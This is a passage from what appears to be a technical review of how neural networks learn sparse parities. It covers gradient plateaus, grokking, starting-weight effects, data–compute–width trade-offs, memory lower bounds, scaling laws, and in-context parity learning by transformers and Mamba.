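Accuracy doesn't rise with the relevant weights, even though they grow from the first step. Barak and colleagues use a simplified PolyNet to show why. The inputs form k equal blocks with one relevant bit in each, and the network multiplies k weighted sums, one per block. When the loss is minus the correlation, the population gradient is zero on every irrelevant weight, and on each relevant weight it has the same size as the product of the other k − 1 relevant weights.

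For k = 3, suppose all weights start at 1 and training takes infinitely small steps. Each relevant weight v then grows at rate v², so v = 1/(1 − t) at time t. The weight takes half a unit of time to grow from 1 to 2, a quarter from 2 to 4 and an eighth from 4 to 8, and it becomes infinite at t = 1.

Accuracy depends on whether v outweighs the irrelevant inputs. With n = 300, each block has 99 of them, and their sum is typically around 10 in size. If they outweigh the relevant bit in even one block, the sign of that block's sum is a coin flip, and so is the sign of the product. The accuracy is therefore ½ + ½p³, where p is the chance that the relevant bit dominates in a given block. The formula gives these values:

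| Share of training time elapsed | Relevant weight | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 50.2% |
| 75% | 4 | 51.5% |
| 90% | 10 | 66% |
| 95% | 20 | 94% |
| 97% | 30 | 99.6% |

The relevant weights quadruple before the accuracy moves by two percentage points. This happens because each relevant weight speeds up the growth of the others, and because the output is useful only when the relevant bits dominate in all three blocks at once. Barak and colleagues prove that when k is at least 3, the share of training time spent with an error of at least 49% approaches 100% as n grows.

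Ordinary networks have no such exact solution, but their weights can be tracked. In Barak and colleagues' plots, the relevant weights drift steadily while the loss is flat, and the loss falls only once they are larger than all the irrelevant ones. One measure of this progress is the largest distance any weight has moved from its starting value. A consistent push makes this distance grow in proportion to the number of steps, while random errors alone make it grow only as the square root of that number. The measure therefore distinguishes a run with parity labels from a run with random labels long before the accuracy does.

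Some networks learn without the plateau. With large batches, the error fell steadily from the start in networks whose 1,000 hidden units raised their sums to the power k. ReLU networks plateaued at every batch size. Barak and colleagues could not explain why the activation function makes this difference.

### Memorising first, generalising later

The experiments so far used fresh examples at every step. When training reuses a small dataset, the network can reach zero training error by memorising the labels, without finding S. It sometimes finds S much later. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking".

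Barak and colleagues trained a network of 100 ReLU units on datasets of different sizes. With plenty of examples, training and test accuracy rose together. With very few, the network never generalised. At sizes in between, it showed grokking, meaning that test accuracy rose long after training accuracy. Weight decay affected the dataset sizes at which this happened. More decay let the network generalise from fewer examples, but too much stopped it from learning at all.

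Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023), in *A Tale of Two Circuits*, looked inside such a network. They used n = 40, k = 3, a hidden layer of 1,000 ReLU units and 1,000 training examples. Picking one of the 9,880 possible sets of three inputs takes roughly 13 bits of information, and 1,000 one-bit labels can supply far more than that. But 1,000 examples is much less data than the gradient argument would require if the examples were fresh. The network first fitted all the training labels while its test accuracy stayed near chance. Much later, test accuracy jumped to 100%.

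To find out which units mattered, Merrill and colleagues removed those with the smallest incoming weights for as long as the network's predictions stayed the same. Before the jump, the predictions depended on a large part of the hidden layer. Afterwards, six units were enough in three of the five runs and eight in the other two. A network would need eight units if each detected one pattern of the three relevant bits, and they show that a more compact version needs six. They suspect that the trained networks use something similar. A solution with four units exists, but training did not produce it.

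These few units did not stand out until shortly before the jump, when their weights began to grow quickly while the weights of most other units shrank. Merrill and colleagues attribute the shrinking to weight decay. The loss they used is zero for any example that the network gets right by a wide enough margin, so after memorisation the training examples produce little or no gradient. Weight decay keeps reducing the outputs, however, and examples that fall below the margin start to produce gradients again. Merrill and colleagues think the growth of the small group probably causes the network to generalise, but they observed the two happening together and didn't intervene on the weights to test it.

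*Two Speeds of Learning* (Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues, 2026) tested a common account in which the hidden layers barely change during memorisation and start learning useful features only when generalisation begins. The tests covered several tasks, including the same parity problem with n = 40 and k = 3. Chou and colleagues treated the final layer, or readout, separately from the representation that the earlier layers feed into it. To judge the representation, they projected it at random onto fewer and fewer dimensions and recorded how few were enough for a linear rule to separate the labels, with a better representation needing fewer.

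The representation improved gradually. Across tasks and architectures, roughly 20% to 80% of the total improvement on training inputs, and 5% to 50% on test inputs, came before test accuracy started to rise. Meanwhile, the direction in which the readout was learning suited the training examples much better than the test examples. That imbalance was much smaller in comparison runs without delayed generalisation. The results contradict a strict version of the common account, but in some settings only about 5% of the improvement on test inputs came early, so nearly all the useful change there did come late.

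The readout may even cause some of the delay. In experiments with n = 10 and k = 3, Singh and colleagues estimated how many distinct functions each network's hidden units compute. Networks with more distinct functions could fit the training data sooner, but beyond a certain point they took longer to generalise. Singh and colleagues suggest, but have not directly tested, that a readout able to fit the data quickly removes the error that would otherwise push the hidden units towards the relevant bits.

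The length of the delay depends on the optimiser as well as the data. *Egalitarian Gradient Descent* (2025) describes long plateaus in test error under plain gradient descent for parities of 2 bits out of 400, 3 out of 100 and 4 out of 50. It proposes shortening these plateaus by changing how the hidden weights are updated.

### Starting weights and parities of almost all bits

Networks learned parities of two to four bits with all three distributions of starting weights. But for parities of all the bits, or all but a few, whether a network learns anything depends on the distribution. There are too few of these parities for the counting argument to show whether they can be learned.

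Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues (2024) prove in *Learning High-Degree Parities* that a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units can learn the full parity of n bits when its hidden weights start as random signs. On any input, the weighted sum in such a unit is n − 2d, where d is the number of positions where the input and the weights differ in sign. Flipping one input bit changes d by one and also flips the parity, so the sum determines the parity, up to a sign that is fixed for each unit. With n = 4, the possible sums are 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, and the parity alternates between consecutive sums.

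Before training, the hidden layer thus already contains what the network needs to compute the parity. With on the order of n⁴ hidden units, one population-gradient step on the output weights gives perfect accuracy. The same method needs about n⁶ units for parities that leave out one or two bits.

Gaussian starting weights break this relationship, because flipping a bit changes the sum by a different amount at each position. Abbe and colleagues prove that with these weights, noisy gradient descent using the negative correlation as its loss fails on any parity of at least half the bits, unless the network or the number of steps is exponentially large. A later theorem by Shoshani and Shamir is consistent with this result and also covers parities of fewer bits.

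The proof compares the population gradient for the true labels with the gradient for random labels. Abbe and colleagues define the gradient alignment as the squared length of the difference between the two, averaged over the starting weights. If it stays below ε when Gaussian noise of the size that builds up during training is added to those weights, the accuracy after T steps is at most

½ + T√ε/(2τ),

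where τ is the standard deviation of the noise at each step. With Gaussian starting weights, ε is exponentially small in n.

Abbe and colleagues also study initializations between these two cases, starting from random signs and adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. They prove that the network still learns the full parity if σ is at most a constant divided by n, and that it fails if σ is above some fixed value. It is not known what happens between these two bounds. They also trained a network with three hidden layers on the full parity of 50 bits, using a more standard loss. It learned to some extent at σ = 0.1 and 0.2, but with more bits there was no learning at those values.

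The network also failed when its weights started at −2, −1, 1 or 2 with equal probability, and when they started as random signs with some set to zero. In both cases the weights differ in size, so flipping a bit doesn't always change the sum by the same amount.

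## How do data, compute and network size trade off?

Methods for learning a sparse parity use very different proportions of examples, computation and memory. The table below compares them at two problem sizes. Most of the measured times come from Sutro Group's *Sparse Parity* (2026), a practical guide based on 34 experiments. The network results for n = 50 come from *Pareto Frontiers in Deep Feature Learning* (Edelman, Goel and colleagues, 2023), the conference version of *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning*.

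| Method | Growth | n = 20, k = 3 | n = 50, k = 3 | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any method | k log n examples | at least 11 examples | at least 15 examples | Lower bound |
| Subset search | k log n examples, nᵏ sets | 1,140 sets | 19,600 sets | Exact count |
| Subset search in random order | as above | 881 tries, 11 ms | 11,291 tries, 142 ms | Measured (Sutro Group) |
| Gaussian elimination | n examples, n³ steps | 21 examples, 0.5 ms | 51 examples, 2.1 ms | Measured (Sutro Group) |
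| Gradient descent, fresh examples | n^(k − 1) to nᵏ examples | 400 to 8,000 | 2,500 to 125,000 | Theory, constants left out |
| Gradient descent, reused examples | no known formula | 500 examples, 120 ms | 1,000 examples with 10,000 hidden units, or 2,000 with 100 | Measured (Sutro Group; Edelman and colleagues) |

At k = 3, subset search and elimination both grow as n³, so neither is much faster on small problems. Elimination is much faster at larger k. With n = 50 and k = 10, there are about 10 billion possible sets to search, while elimination still takes on the order of 125,000 steps.

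Elimination needs slightly more than n + 1 random examples to succeed with high probability. *Time-Space Tradeoffs for Learning from Small Test Spaces* (2017) describes n + 1 as enough, but the chance that n + 1 examples determine every unknown is about 58%. With n + 10 examples it is 99.9%.

On 20 bits, elimination was about 240 times faster than gradient descent. The guide is less reliable on 50 bits. In one entry, direct training of a network got stuck at 54% accuracy, while in another it succeeded after 292 passes through the data. At this size, all 50 of Edelman and colleagues' runs with 2,000 examples and 100 hidden units succeeded. The guide also lists a very fast method that flips one input bit at a time and checks whether the label changes. That method requires choosing the inputs, so it doesn't solve the problem of learning from random examples.

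### Four ways to pay

Edelman and colleagues restate the SQ lower bound as a limit on four resources together. Suppose a network has r weights and trains for T steps, and each gradient may be wrong by up to τ in the least helpful way. With N possible sets, there is always some parity for which the chance of making any progress is at most

2rT/(τ²N).

A precision of τ takes about 1/τ² examples, so the chance of success is limited by the product of weights, steps and examples, divided by the number of sets. A learner short of one resource can use more of another, or accept a low chance of success and make many attempts.

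The formula gives no information for small problems. With n = 50 and k = 3, N is 19,600. A network with 100 hidden units has more than 5,000 weights, so the limit is already above 1 after two steps. With n = 1,000 and k = 10, N is about 2.6 × 10²³, so a million weights, a million steps and a million examples would give a chance of at most about 1 in 130,000, ignoring logarithmic factors.

The bound doesn't guarantee that a real network can make these trade-offs. Extra width doesn't reduce the data requirement if the hidden weights barely change during training, because the network then only combines fixed features. Edelman and colleagues cite a proof that any such method needs on the order of nᵏ examples, however wide the network is.

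### Why a wider network can need less data

When the hidden weights move, the amount of data each unit needs depends on its starting weights through the Fourier gap. Edelman and colleagues make this precise with a sparse initialization, in which each hidden unit starts with weight 1 on s randomly chosen inputs and 0 on the rest.

In the earlier example with n = 51 and k = 4, a unit with equal weights on all its inputs needed a batch of about 380,000 examples to bring the noise down to the size of the gradient. If the unit instead starts with just 11 inputs, and all four relevant bits are among them, its gradient is a Fourier coefficient of the majority of 11 bits, about 0.014, and a batch of roughly 2,700 is enough. Only about one unit in 757 starts with all four relevant bits, so a network needs a few thousand units to be fairly sure of having several that do.

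For even k, Edelman and colleagues prove that a network of this kind learns the parity with a width of order (n/s)ᵏ and about s^(k − 1) n² log n examples. If s is a fixed share of n, the width doesn't depend on n, but the network needs about n^(k + 1) examples. If s is constant, the network needs only about n² log n examples, but the width rises to order nᵏ.

Units can also start with s inputs, where s < k. If all s are relevant, training needs to find only the remaining k − s. For this case, the paper proves that one gradient step produces a small group of units that approximately computes the parity, but not that further training would preserve this group.

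To test the trade-off, Edelman and colleagues trained about 200,000 networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units. They varied n from 50 to 300, the width from 10 to 100,000 units and the dataset from 100 to a million examples, with k = 3 or 4. Each setting had 50 runs of up to 100,000 steps, with batches of 32. A run succeeded if its test error fell to 10% or less. These are the success rates for k = 3 in four settings:

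| Setting | 10 units | 100 units | 1,000 units | 10,000 units | 100,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| n = 50, 1,000 examples | 4% | 20% | 70% | 98% | 100% |
| n = 100, 3,000 examples | 6% | 2% | 26% | 56% | 96% |
| n = 50, 600 examples | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% | 14% |
| n = 50, 600 examples, sparse start | 0% | 0% | 2% | 72% | 94% |

Greater width almost always helped, although one might expect a network with 100,000 units to memorise 1,000 labels and never generalise. The sparse start in the last row gives each unit two random inputs, the number that worked best in smaller tests, though the paper has no full explanation for this. The sparse start also helped when training used fresh examples at every step. For n = 300 and k = 4, standard starting weights succeeded in one run out of 50 at the largest width and never at smaller ones, while the sparse start succeeded in every run with 3,000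 units or more.

These runs need fewer examples, but not less computation. A full run with 1,000 examples uses each one about 3,200 times and, if the network has 10,000 units, updates half a million weights at every step. Subset search would have to check only 19,600 sets.

In a smaller experiment, Edelman and colleagues directly tested whether learning depends on a few units with lucky starting weights. They trained a network of 100 units on a parity with n = 50 and k = 5, and kept the five units with the largest final weights. They then reset these five to their starting weights and trained them alone, repeating this with ten different sequences of examples. The small network learned quickly, while most networks of five freshly drawn units did not. This is good evidence that the starting weights mattered, though the experiment covered only one problem and used sparse starting weights.

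More data sometimes lowered the success rate. For n = 100, k = 3 and ten hidden units, the rate was 56% with 10,000 examples, 4% with 30,000 and 50% with a million. The theory doesn't predict this dip, and the paper doesn't explain it, noting only that its location depends on weight decay. The experiments also aren't detailed enough to measure how the smallest workable dataset grows with n, k and width.

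Edelman and colleagues also tested wide, sparsely initialized networks on 16 real tabular classification datasets. Width usually helped there too. But when they trained on only 1% of the data, where the approach should matter most, random forests (averages of many decision trees) had lower error on 14 of the 16 datasets.

### Matching the lower bound with sign gradients

The theorems so far need more examples than the SQ bound suggests. *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems* (Kou, Gu and colleagues, 2024) closes the gap with sign gradient descent, which uses only the sign of each gradient. Its version also treats any gradient whose size is below a threshold as zero.

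Each hidden unit raises its weighted sum to the power k and has a fixed output weight of +1 or −1. All hidden weights start as random signs. When the loss is minus the correlation, the population gradient has the same form as in the simplified PolyNet. It is zero for irrelevant weights, and for each relevant weight it is proportional to the product of the other k − 1 relevant weights.

If a unit's output sign equals the product of its relevant starting signs, its gradient pushes the relevant weights outwards. Weight decay pulls them inwards by the same amount, so they stay at +1 or −1 while the irrelevant weights shrink towards zero. In the other units, all the weights shrink. What remains is a sum over every combination of signs on the relevant bits. For k = 2 it is proportional to

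2(x₁ + x₂)² − 2(x₁ − x₂)² = 8x₁x₂,

which has the same sign as the parity. The 2ᵏ sign patterns must all appear in roughly equal numbers, which is why the network needs a width that is exponential in k, written 2^Θ(k). The width doesn't have to grow with n.

A batch of about n^(k − 1) examples is large enough to get the signs right, and the number of steps grows only as log n, so the total is n^(k − 1) examples, up to logarithmic factors. The SQ bound of nᵏ counts queries rather than examples, and each example supplies n queries per unit. Kou and colleagues therefore count about nᵏ queries in total for fixed k, which matches the bound. By the same count, the theorems of Barak and colleagues and of Edelman and colleagues need about n^(k + 2) queries.

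The theorem allows k to grow with n, but no faster than about √n. This limit arises because the width must be at least of order 5ᵏ and n must be at least of order (log width)², so n must be at least of order k². The earlier theorem by Barak and colleagues required n to be of order k⁴.

The construction also uses k as an input, because both the power in each hidden unit and the gradient threshold depend on it. A standard ReLU network has no such advantage. In tests with n = 8, 16 and 20 for k = 2, 3 and 4, respectively, the method reached average accuracies of 99.7%, 97.8% and 96.9%. These runs confirm that the method works, but they can't test the exponent because they use only one value of n for each k.

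### Width, precision and rounds

Two units with nearly the same weights give nearly the same gradients, so counting units overstates how much a network can learn from its gradients. Singh and colleagues instead measure effective width, roughly the number of independent functions needed to approximate all the hidden units. For example, a thousand copies of one unit have an effective width of 1.

Their main result for parities is that the gradient contains information about S only once the effective width reaches about n^(k − 1)τ², up to logarithmic factors. The upper bound on this width comes from a network that identifies S from a single round of gradients. Each unit sums a pool of s inputs, and the designer chooses the pools so that any k − 1 positions appear together in at least one of them. When a pool contains all the relevant bits except perhaps one, the gradient on that last bit can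 be distinguished from the others.

With n = 50 and k = 3, there are 1,225 pairs of positions. A pool of ten positions covers 45 pairs, so the network needs at least 28 pools to cover them all. For k = 3, the signal is inversely proportional to s, the number of inputs a unit sums. A unit that sums a pool of ten gets a signal about five times as strong as one that sums all 50 inputs, and needs about 25 times fewer examples to detect it. The increase in units roughly cancels the saving in examples.

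This suggests that effective width times the number of fresh examples should be about n^(k − 1), and that a narrow network could make up for its small width by training for more rounds. That step is unproven. It assumes that examples from successive rounds add up as they would if the weights stayed fixed, and that networks don't gain from subtle combinations of positive and negative weights. Without the second assumption, the proven lower bound is smaller by a factor of n.

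In experiments with k = 3 and n = 5, 7, 9 and 11, the effective width summed over all training steps grew roughly as n², as predicted. This range of n is narrow, and the estimate of effective width is only an upper bound. Singh and colleagues saw slower generalisation in some networks with many distinct functions, while Edelman and colleagues found that more units almost never hurt. These results use different measures of width, so they don't directly contradict each other, but they leave open how much width is useful.

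### Memory as another limit

Learning a parity of unknown size requires either a large memory or exponentially many examples. Raz (2016), in *Fast Learning Requires Good Memory*, puts the memory threshold at n²/25 bits for n input bits, even for a learner with unlimited computing power. At n = 1,000, that is 40,000 bits, enough to store only about 40 examples.

The original theorem covers learners that read each example once, but training on a fixed dataset reads each example many times. *Tight Time-Space Lower Bounds for Constant-Pass Learning* (2023) describes a later result by Garg, Raz and Tal that extends the idea to learners that make two passes. Such a learner still needs a number of examples exponential in √n if its memory grows more slowly than n^1.5.

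Kol, Raz and Tal (2016), in *Time-Space Hardness of Learning Sparse Parities*, proved that a learner of sparse parities needs either memory of order nk or a number of examples exponential in k. When k is fixed, this lower bound on examples is a constant. Their results rule out learning from polynomially many examples with memory proportional to n only if k grows faster than log n/log log n.

A simple learner can find a three-bit parity with very little memory. It tests one candidate set at a time on fresh examples, moves to the next set after the first wrong prediction, and stops after 25 correct predictions in a row. For n = 50, it stores only the index of the current set and a count of correct predictions, which together take 20 bits. Rejecting a wrong set takes two examples on average, so the whole search uses at most about 40,000 examples.

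Neural networks have far more memory than n²/25 bits. For 50 inputs, that is only 100 bits, while a layer of ten hidden units has 500 weights, or 16,000 bits at 32 bits each. So lack of memory doesn't explain why gradient descent is slow to learn small parities.

### Many parities and smooth scaling laws

A network learns a single parity abruptly, but the average loss of large language models falls smoothly as they grow or train on more data. This loss roughly follows a power law, in which multiplying the size by ten always divides the reducible part of the loss by the same factor. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses a mixture of sparse parities to show how a smooth curve can be the sum of many abrupt changes.

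Their task combines 500 parities, each computed on three of the same 100 input bits. Another 500 input bits, exactly one of which is on, indicate which parity applies. The i-th most common parity has a frequency proportional to i^−(α + 1), and α is 0.4 in the main experiment. A batch of 20,000 examples then contains about 6,900 of the most common parity and about one of the rarest.

If a network learns the parities in order of frequency, the loss after it has learned q of them is roughly proportional to q^−α. If each parity takes up the same number of weights, q grows in proportion to network size, and the loss falls with exponent α. If each parity needs a fixed number of its own examples, q grows as the dataset size to the power 1/(α + 1), and the loss falls with exponent α/(α + 1), or about 0.29. Ten times as much data would then roughly halve the loss.

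Michaud and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer of 10 to 500 ReLU units. The loss on each parity stayed flat and then dropped, roughly in order of frequency, while the average loss followed a power law. So average loss can fall smoothly even when each parity is learned abruptly. But the experiment doesn't explain where power laws come from, because the researchers chose parity frequencies that follow one.

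The predicted exponents are also only approximate. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) repeated the experiment with different settings of the Adam optimiser and found that the exponents depended on the settings, none of which matched the predictions exactly. With the best-performing settings, the exponents for training steps and for network size mostly lay between α/(α + 1), which Michaud and colleagues predicted for training steps, and α, which comes from a rival "Domino" model.

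Language also differs from the parity mixture, in which each input depends on exactly one skill that the network either has or lacks. Michaud and colleagues studied a family of language models with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, not counting those that encode the vocabulary. The models' prediction of some words improved abruptly at one model size, but for most words the loss improved at several sizes. They suggest that predicting these words draws on many skills at once, but gradual improvement within a single skill would produce much the same pattern.

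## Do sequence models learn parities from prompts?

Ordinary training finds small parities, although slowly. The results for learning from prompts are less consistent. Four teams trained small sequence models on nearly the same task, in which two of ten input bits are relevant, and accuracy ranged from chance to almost perfect. Most of the successes do not show whether a model can learn a parity that was not in its meta-training, because every test parity could also appear there.

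### Ordinary training beat the in-context learners

In 2023, Bhattamishra and colleagues tested five architectures on parity prompts: a transformer, an LSTM, DSS (a state-space model), Hyena (which uses long convolutions instead of attention) and RetNet (which they class as a hybrid). For each prompt they drew S uniformly from all sets of k positions. They tuned each architecture's depth, width and learning rate, and trained for up to 500,000 steps. They then measured accuracy on the 140th input of each of 1,280 prompts, after 139 labelled examples.

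They compared the models with two simpler methods that used the same number of examples. One was a nearest-neighbour rule, which predicts from the labels of the most similar inputs. The other was in-weights learning, in which a feedforward network with one hidden layer was trained from scratch on those examples.

| Learner | n = 10, k = 2 | n = 20, k = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 53.7% | 49.1% |
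| Hyena | 52.0% | 47.6% |
| LSTM | 51.1% | 50.0% |
| DSS | 49.7% | 51.2% |
| RetNet | 48.7% | 51.1% |
| Nearest neighbour | 81.7% | 55.3% |
| Feedforward network | 100.0% | 50.2% |

On ten bits, a feedforward network trained by ordinary gradient descent found the parity, but none of the in-context learners did. So learning from a prompt does not automatically avoid gradient descent's trouble with parities. The feedforward network had to train again for each new S, but it needed only 139 examples. The transformer had already trained on parity prompts for hundreds of thousands of steps and still couldn't use the examples in a new prompt to find the parity.

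Ordinary training also failed on the 20-bit problem, so the result doesn't distinguish the two ways of learning. The prompts contained enough information, since Gaussian elimination would easily succeed with 139 examples. Every method tested also stayed near 50% when S could be any subset of the 20 bits.

The nearest-neighbour rule does well on ten bits without identifying S. There are only 1,024 possible inputs, so among 139 random examples the closest one usually differs from the new input in a single bit. Eight times out of ten that bit is outside S, so the two labels match. With exact matches and larger distances included, the rule's expected accuracy is about 79%, close to the measured 81.7%. With 20 bits, the closest example usually differs in four or five places, so its label is only slightly better than a guess.

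Transformers can learn this rule. When Bhattamishra and colleagues labelled most of a prompt by the nearest-neighbour rule, again with ten bits, the transformer predicted those labels perfectly. A transformer could therefore have reached about 80% on two-bit parities by using this rule, but the one meta-trained on parities did not.

Transformers can learn other logical functions from prompts. With 28 bits and 70 examples per prompt, the transformer reached 100% accuracy on conjunctions, which output 1 only if certain bits all have specified values. There are more than 22 trillion such functions, so training can't have covered most of them. The transformer also succeeded on sparse parities when every prompt began with k examples that directly revealed S, each with one relevant bit set to 1 and all other bits set to 0.

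The transformer's 53.7% may not reflect any learning from the examples. Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2024), in *Task Diversity Shortens the In-Context Learning Plateau*, point out that a model can score about 55% on this task by looking only at the new input. If that input has five ones and five zeros, 25 of the 45 possible pairs of positions combine a one with a zero. The label is therefore 1 for 25 of the 45 parities, and guessing 1 is right 56% of the time. Averaged over all inputs, the best guess of this kind is right 55.5% of the time, so an accuracy a few points above 50% is not evidence of in-context learning.

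### Mamba succeeded where transformers failed

Park and colleagues repeated the ten-bit task in 2024 and found that Mamba could solve it with as few as two layers. Transformers did no better than guessing, even with 24 layers, an embedding width of 768 and a million training steps.

S4-Mamba, a variant with the same overall structure as Mamba but fixed update coefficients, learned the parities about as well, so Mamba's input-dependent updates don't explain its success. Park and colleagues suggest that Mamba benefits from the step-by-step computation of recurrent models or from the short convolution at the start of each block.

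Recurrence can't be the whole explanation, because the LSTM and DSS models that Bhattamishra and colleagues trained on the same task stayed at chance. The training may also have differed, since Park and colleagues increased the number of input bits and examples during training on some tasks and don't specify whether parity was one of them.

Hybrids of Mamba and the transformer also learned the parities. One hybrid replaces the transformer's feedforward blocks with Mamba blocks. MambaFormer does this too, but also begins with a Mamba block and omits the usual encoding of each item's position in the sequence. Over five random seeds, MambaFormer learned the parities about as quickly as Mamba, while the first hybrid took much longer. A transformer with a single Mamba block in front learned them almost as quickly as Mamba.

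Mamba did badly when it had to look up vectors that appeared earlier in the prompt, which transformers do easily, so these results do not make it the better in-context learner overall. MambaFormer handled both parities and lookup.

### The same kind of transformer can succeed after mixed training

Experiments by Kim and colleagues show that Park and colleagues go too far in calling sparse parity "a task Transformer cannot perform". Kim and colleagues used a transformer with 12 layers and a width of 256, a size that had failed in the earlier tests, and prompts of 120 examples with ten input bits each. The model was still on its plateau after a million steps when trained on two-bit parities alone or on three-bit parities alone.

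They then mixed parity prompts with prompts from other tasks. Four of these tasks were forms of regression, in which the label is a number computed from the input by a randomly chosen formula. The remaining one was sparse parity with the other value of k. The table gives the average number of steps until the loss fell clearly below its plateau and, after the slash, until test accuracy passed 95%:

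| Tasks trained together | k = 2 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | not within 1,000,000 | not within 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 26,500 / 43,900 | 60,300 / 82,600 |
| 3 | 6,600 / 7,100 | 9,600 / 14,900 |
| 6 | 2,300 / 3,000 | 3,200 / 5,000 |

Each figure is an average over every combination of tasks that includes the given parity, with three random seeds per combination. Without a partner task, the plateau lasted at least a million steps. Training with one partner task was enough to end it sooner, and more tasks shortened it further.

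The mixed runs used much less parity data than the run on two-bit parities alone, so more parity data can't explain their success. Every training step used 64 prompts, divided equally among the tasks. With six tasks, about 11 of the 64 were two-bit parity prompts, and the model passed 95% accuracy after roughly 32,000 such prompts. The run on two-bit parities alone used 64 million prompts and failed.

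Kim and colleagues also saw shorter plateaus in Mamba and Hyena when they trained the models on linear regression alongside two-bit parity. Hyena was one of the architectures that had stayed near chance in 2023. The earlier failures therefore depend on what the models were trained on, and they don't show that transformers can't identify two or three relevant bits from a prompt.

### Parities left out of meta-training

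All of these experiments drew test parities from the same collection as the training parities. *Task Generalization With AutoRegressive Compositional Structure* (Abedsoltan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead kept some parities out of meta-training and tested the model on those. It says that Bhattamishra and colleagues did the same in their 2023 experiments, but they drew parities uniformly from the whole class and report no such split.

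Abedsoltan and colleagues varied how many of the 45 parities of two bits out of ten a model trained on, then tested it on held-out parities with new inputs. When the model had to give the label directly, its accuracy on held-out parities was only slightly above chance, however many parities it had trained on. With chain of thought, its accuracy became nearly perfect as the number of training parities grew.

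Direct prediction can fail even on parities seen in training, as another of their experiments shows. They trained a model on half of the 1,024 inputs and tested it on the other half, using the same parities in both phases. Direct prediction did badly as the number of parities increased. The model had not learned the task, so it had nothing to transfer to the held-out parities.

This failure isn't surprising given the other results. The model had three layers with one attention head each and was trained only on parity prompts. Much larger transformers trained that way had still failed after a million steps. The experiment can't show whether Mamba, or a transformer after mixed training, would predict held-out parities directly.

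### What transferred with chain of thought

With chain of thought, the model outputs a running parity after each relevant bit instead of only the final label. For S = {2, 4} and the input 01101, it first outputs the second bit, 1, and then the parity of the second and fourth bits, also 1.

The examples in the prompt also contain these intermediate values, which makes the inference problem easier. In every example, the first value equals the second input bit, so a learner can find that position by comparing the value with one column of input bits at a time. Direct prediction lacks this information, so the gap between the two methods doesn't isolate the benefit of writing out steps.

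Chain of thought also worked on larger problems. With n = 15, training on about 122 randomly chosen parities gave more than 95% accuracy on held-out ones for each k from 3 to 7, even though the number of possible sets rises from 455 at k = 3 to 6,435 at k = 7. With k fixed at 3 and n = 10, 15 or 20, the number of training parities needed grew roughly as n log n. For each test, Abedsoltan and colleagues sampled up to 200 held-out parities and used 500 prompts per parity.

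Accuracy on held-out parities depended heavily on which ones were held out. With n = 10 and k = 3, there are 120 possible sets, and the model always processes the positions in increasing order. When Abedsoltan and colleagues trained the model without the eight sets that contain both 4 and 6, its accuracy on those sets was 96.2%. When they instead left out the 20 sets whose middle position is 5, accuracy on those fell to 45.6%, no better than guessing.

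In the second test, the model had seen position 5 as the first or last relevant bit, as in {5, 7, 9} or {1, 3, 5}, but had never needed to select it at the second step. It seems to have learned a separate set of options for each step, so it could combine familiar choices in new ways but could not use a familiar position at a new step. This limit does not show up with random splits, because with enough parities, training covers every option for each step.

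The results of the four studies fit into one table. "Direct" means that the model gives only the final label.

| Study | Model and training | Problem | Result | Held-out parities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhattamishra and colleagues | Transformer, LSTM, DSS, RetNet, Hyena; parity only; direct | n = 10, k = 2 and n = 20, k = 3 | Near chance | No |
| Park and colleagues | Transformer; parity only; direct | n = 10, k = 2 | Chance | No |
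| Park and colleagues | Mamba, S4-Mamba, hybrids; parity only; direct | n = 10, k = 2 | Solved | No |
| Kim and colleagues | Transformer; parity only; direct | n = 10, k = 2 or 3 | Plateau for over a million steps | No |
| Kim and colleagues | Transformer; mixed tasks; direct | n = 10, k = 2 or 3 | Above 95% | No |
| Abedsoltan and colleagues | Small transformer; parity only; direct | n = 10, k = 2 | Slightly above chance | Yes |
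| Abedsoltan and colleagues | Small transformer; parity only; chain of thought | n = 10 to 20, k = 2 to 7 | Above 95% in most tests | Yes |

### Learning a parity or recognising one

The direct successes of Mamba and the mixed-task transformer may reflect a general procedure for finding the relevant bits, or the models may only be recognising parities they memorised in meta-training. Memorisation would have been easy, because the labels of all 1,024 inputs for all 45 parities fit in 46,080 bits, and a 12-layer Mamba model of the kind Park and colleagues used has about 10 million weights. Each parity also came up often enough to memorise. Even in Kim and colleagues' fast six-task runs, the model had been trained on each two-bit parity about 700 times when it passed 95% accuracy.

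Accuracy on familiar parities can't distinguish subset search from memorisation. In both cases the model compares the examples with a list of candidates, and its answers are the same whether it generates that list by a rule or has memorised it.

In *MLPs Learn In-Context on Regression and Classification Tasks*, Tong and Pehlevan (2024) trained transformers and feedforward networks on linear regression prompts whose labels came from a fixed pool of linear functions. With a small pool, the models behaved like a method that considers only the functions in the pool. As the pool grew, they began to behave like ridge regression, a standard method that also works for new linear functions.

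By analogy, 45 parities may be too few to make a model learn a general rule. But the analogy is loose. Linear functions with similar coefficients give similar predictions, so a model that interpolates between familiar functions can get a new one nearly right. Any two different parities are uncorrelated, so interpolation doesn't help it predict a new parity. The number of training functions at which a model switches to a general rule, if it does, could therefore be very different for parities.

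The benefit of mixed training doesn't show whether the model has memorised the parities either. Regression prompts contain no parities, so training on them must give the model something more general than a list of pairs. But that could be an ability to compare examples with candidate functions, which the model might still apply to 45 memorised parities.

Recognition counts as in-context learning under the definition by Garg and colleagues, but it is a much weaker ability than learning an unfamiliar parity, and it could not extend to problems with trillions of possible sets. None of the four studies reports a model that directly predicts held-out parities with high accuracy.

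*Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) suggests that transformers can fail when the set of relevant bits changes, even if they don't have to infer the set from labels. Transformers trained from scratch learned a sparse parity when the hidden set was fixed, but failed on INDEX-PARITY, in which the query determines which two or three inputs to combine. The transformers of Bhattamishra and colleagues, however, could use a set that changed from prompt to prompt when the opening examples revealed it. The results may differ because those models received each string of bits as a single vector, whereas INDEX-PARITY requires retrieving separate inputs from a growing context.

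## What could a model compute from the examples in a prompt, and does the hardness result apply?

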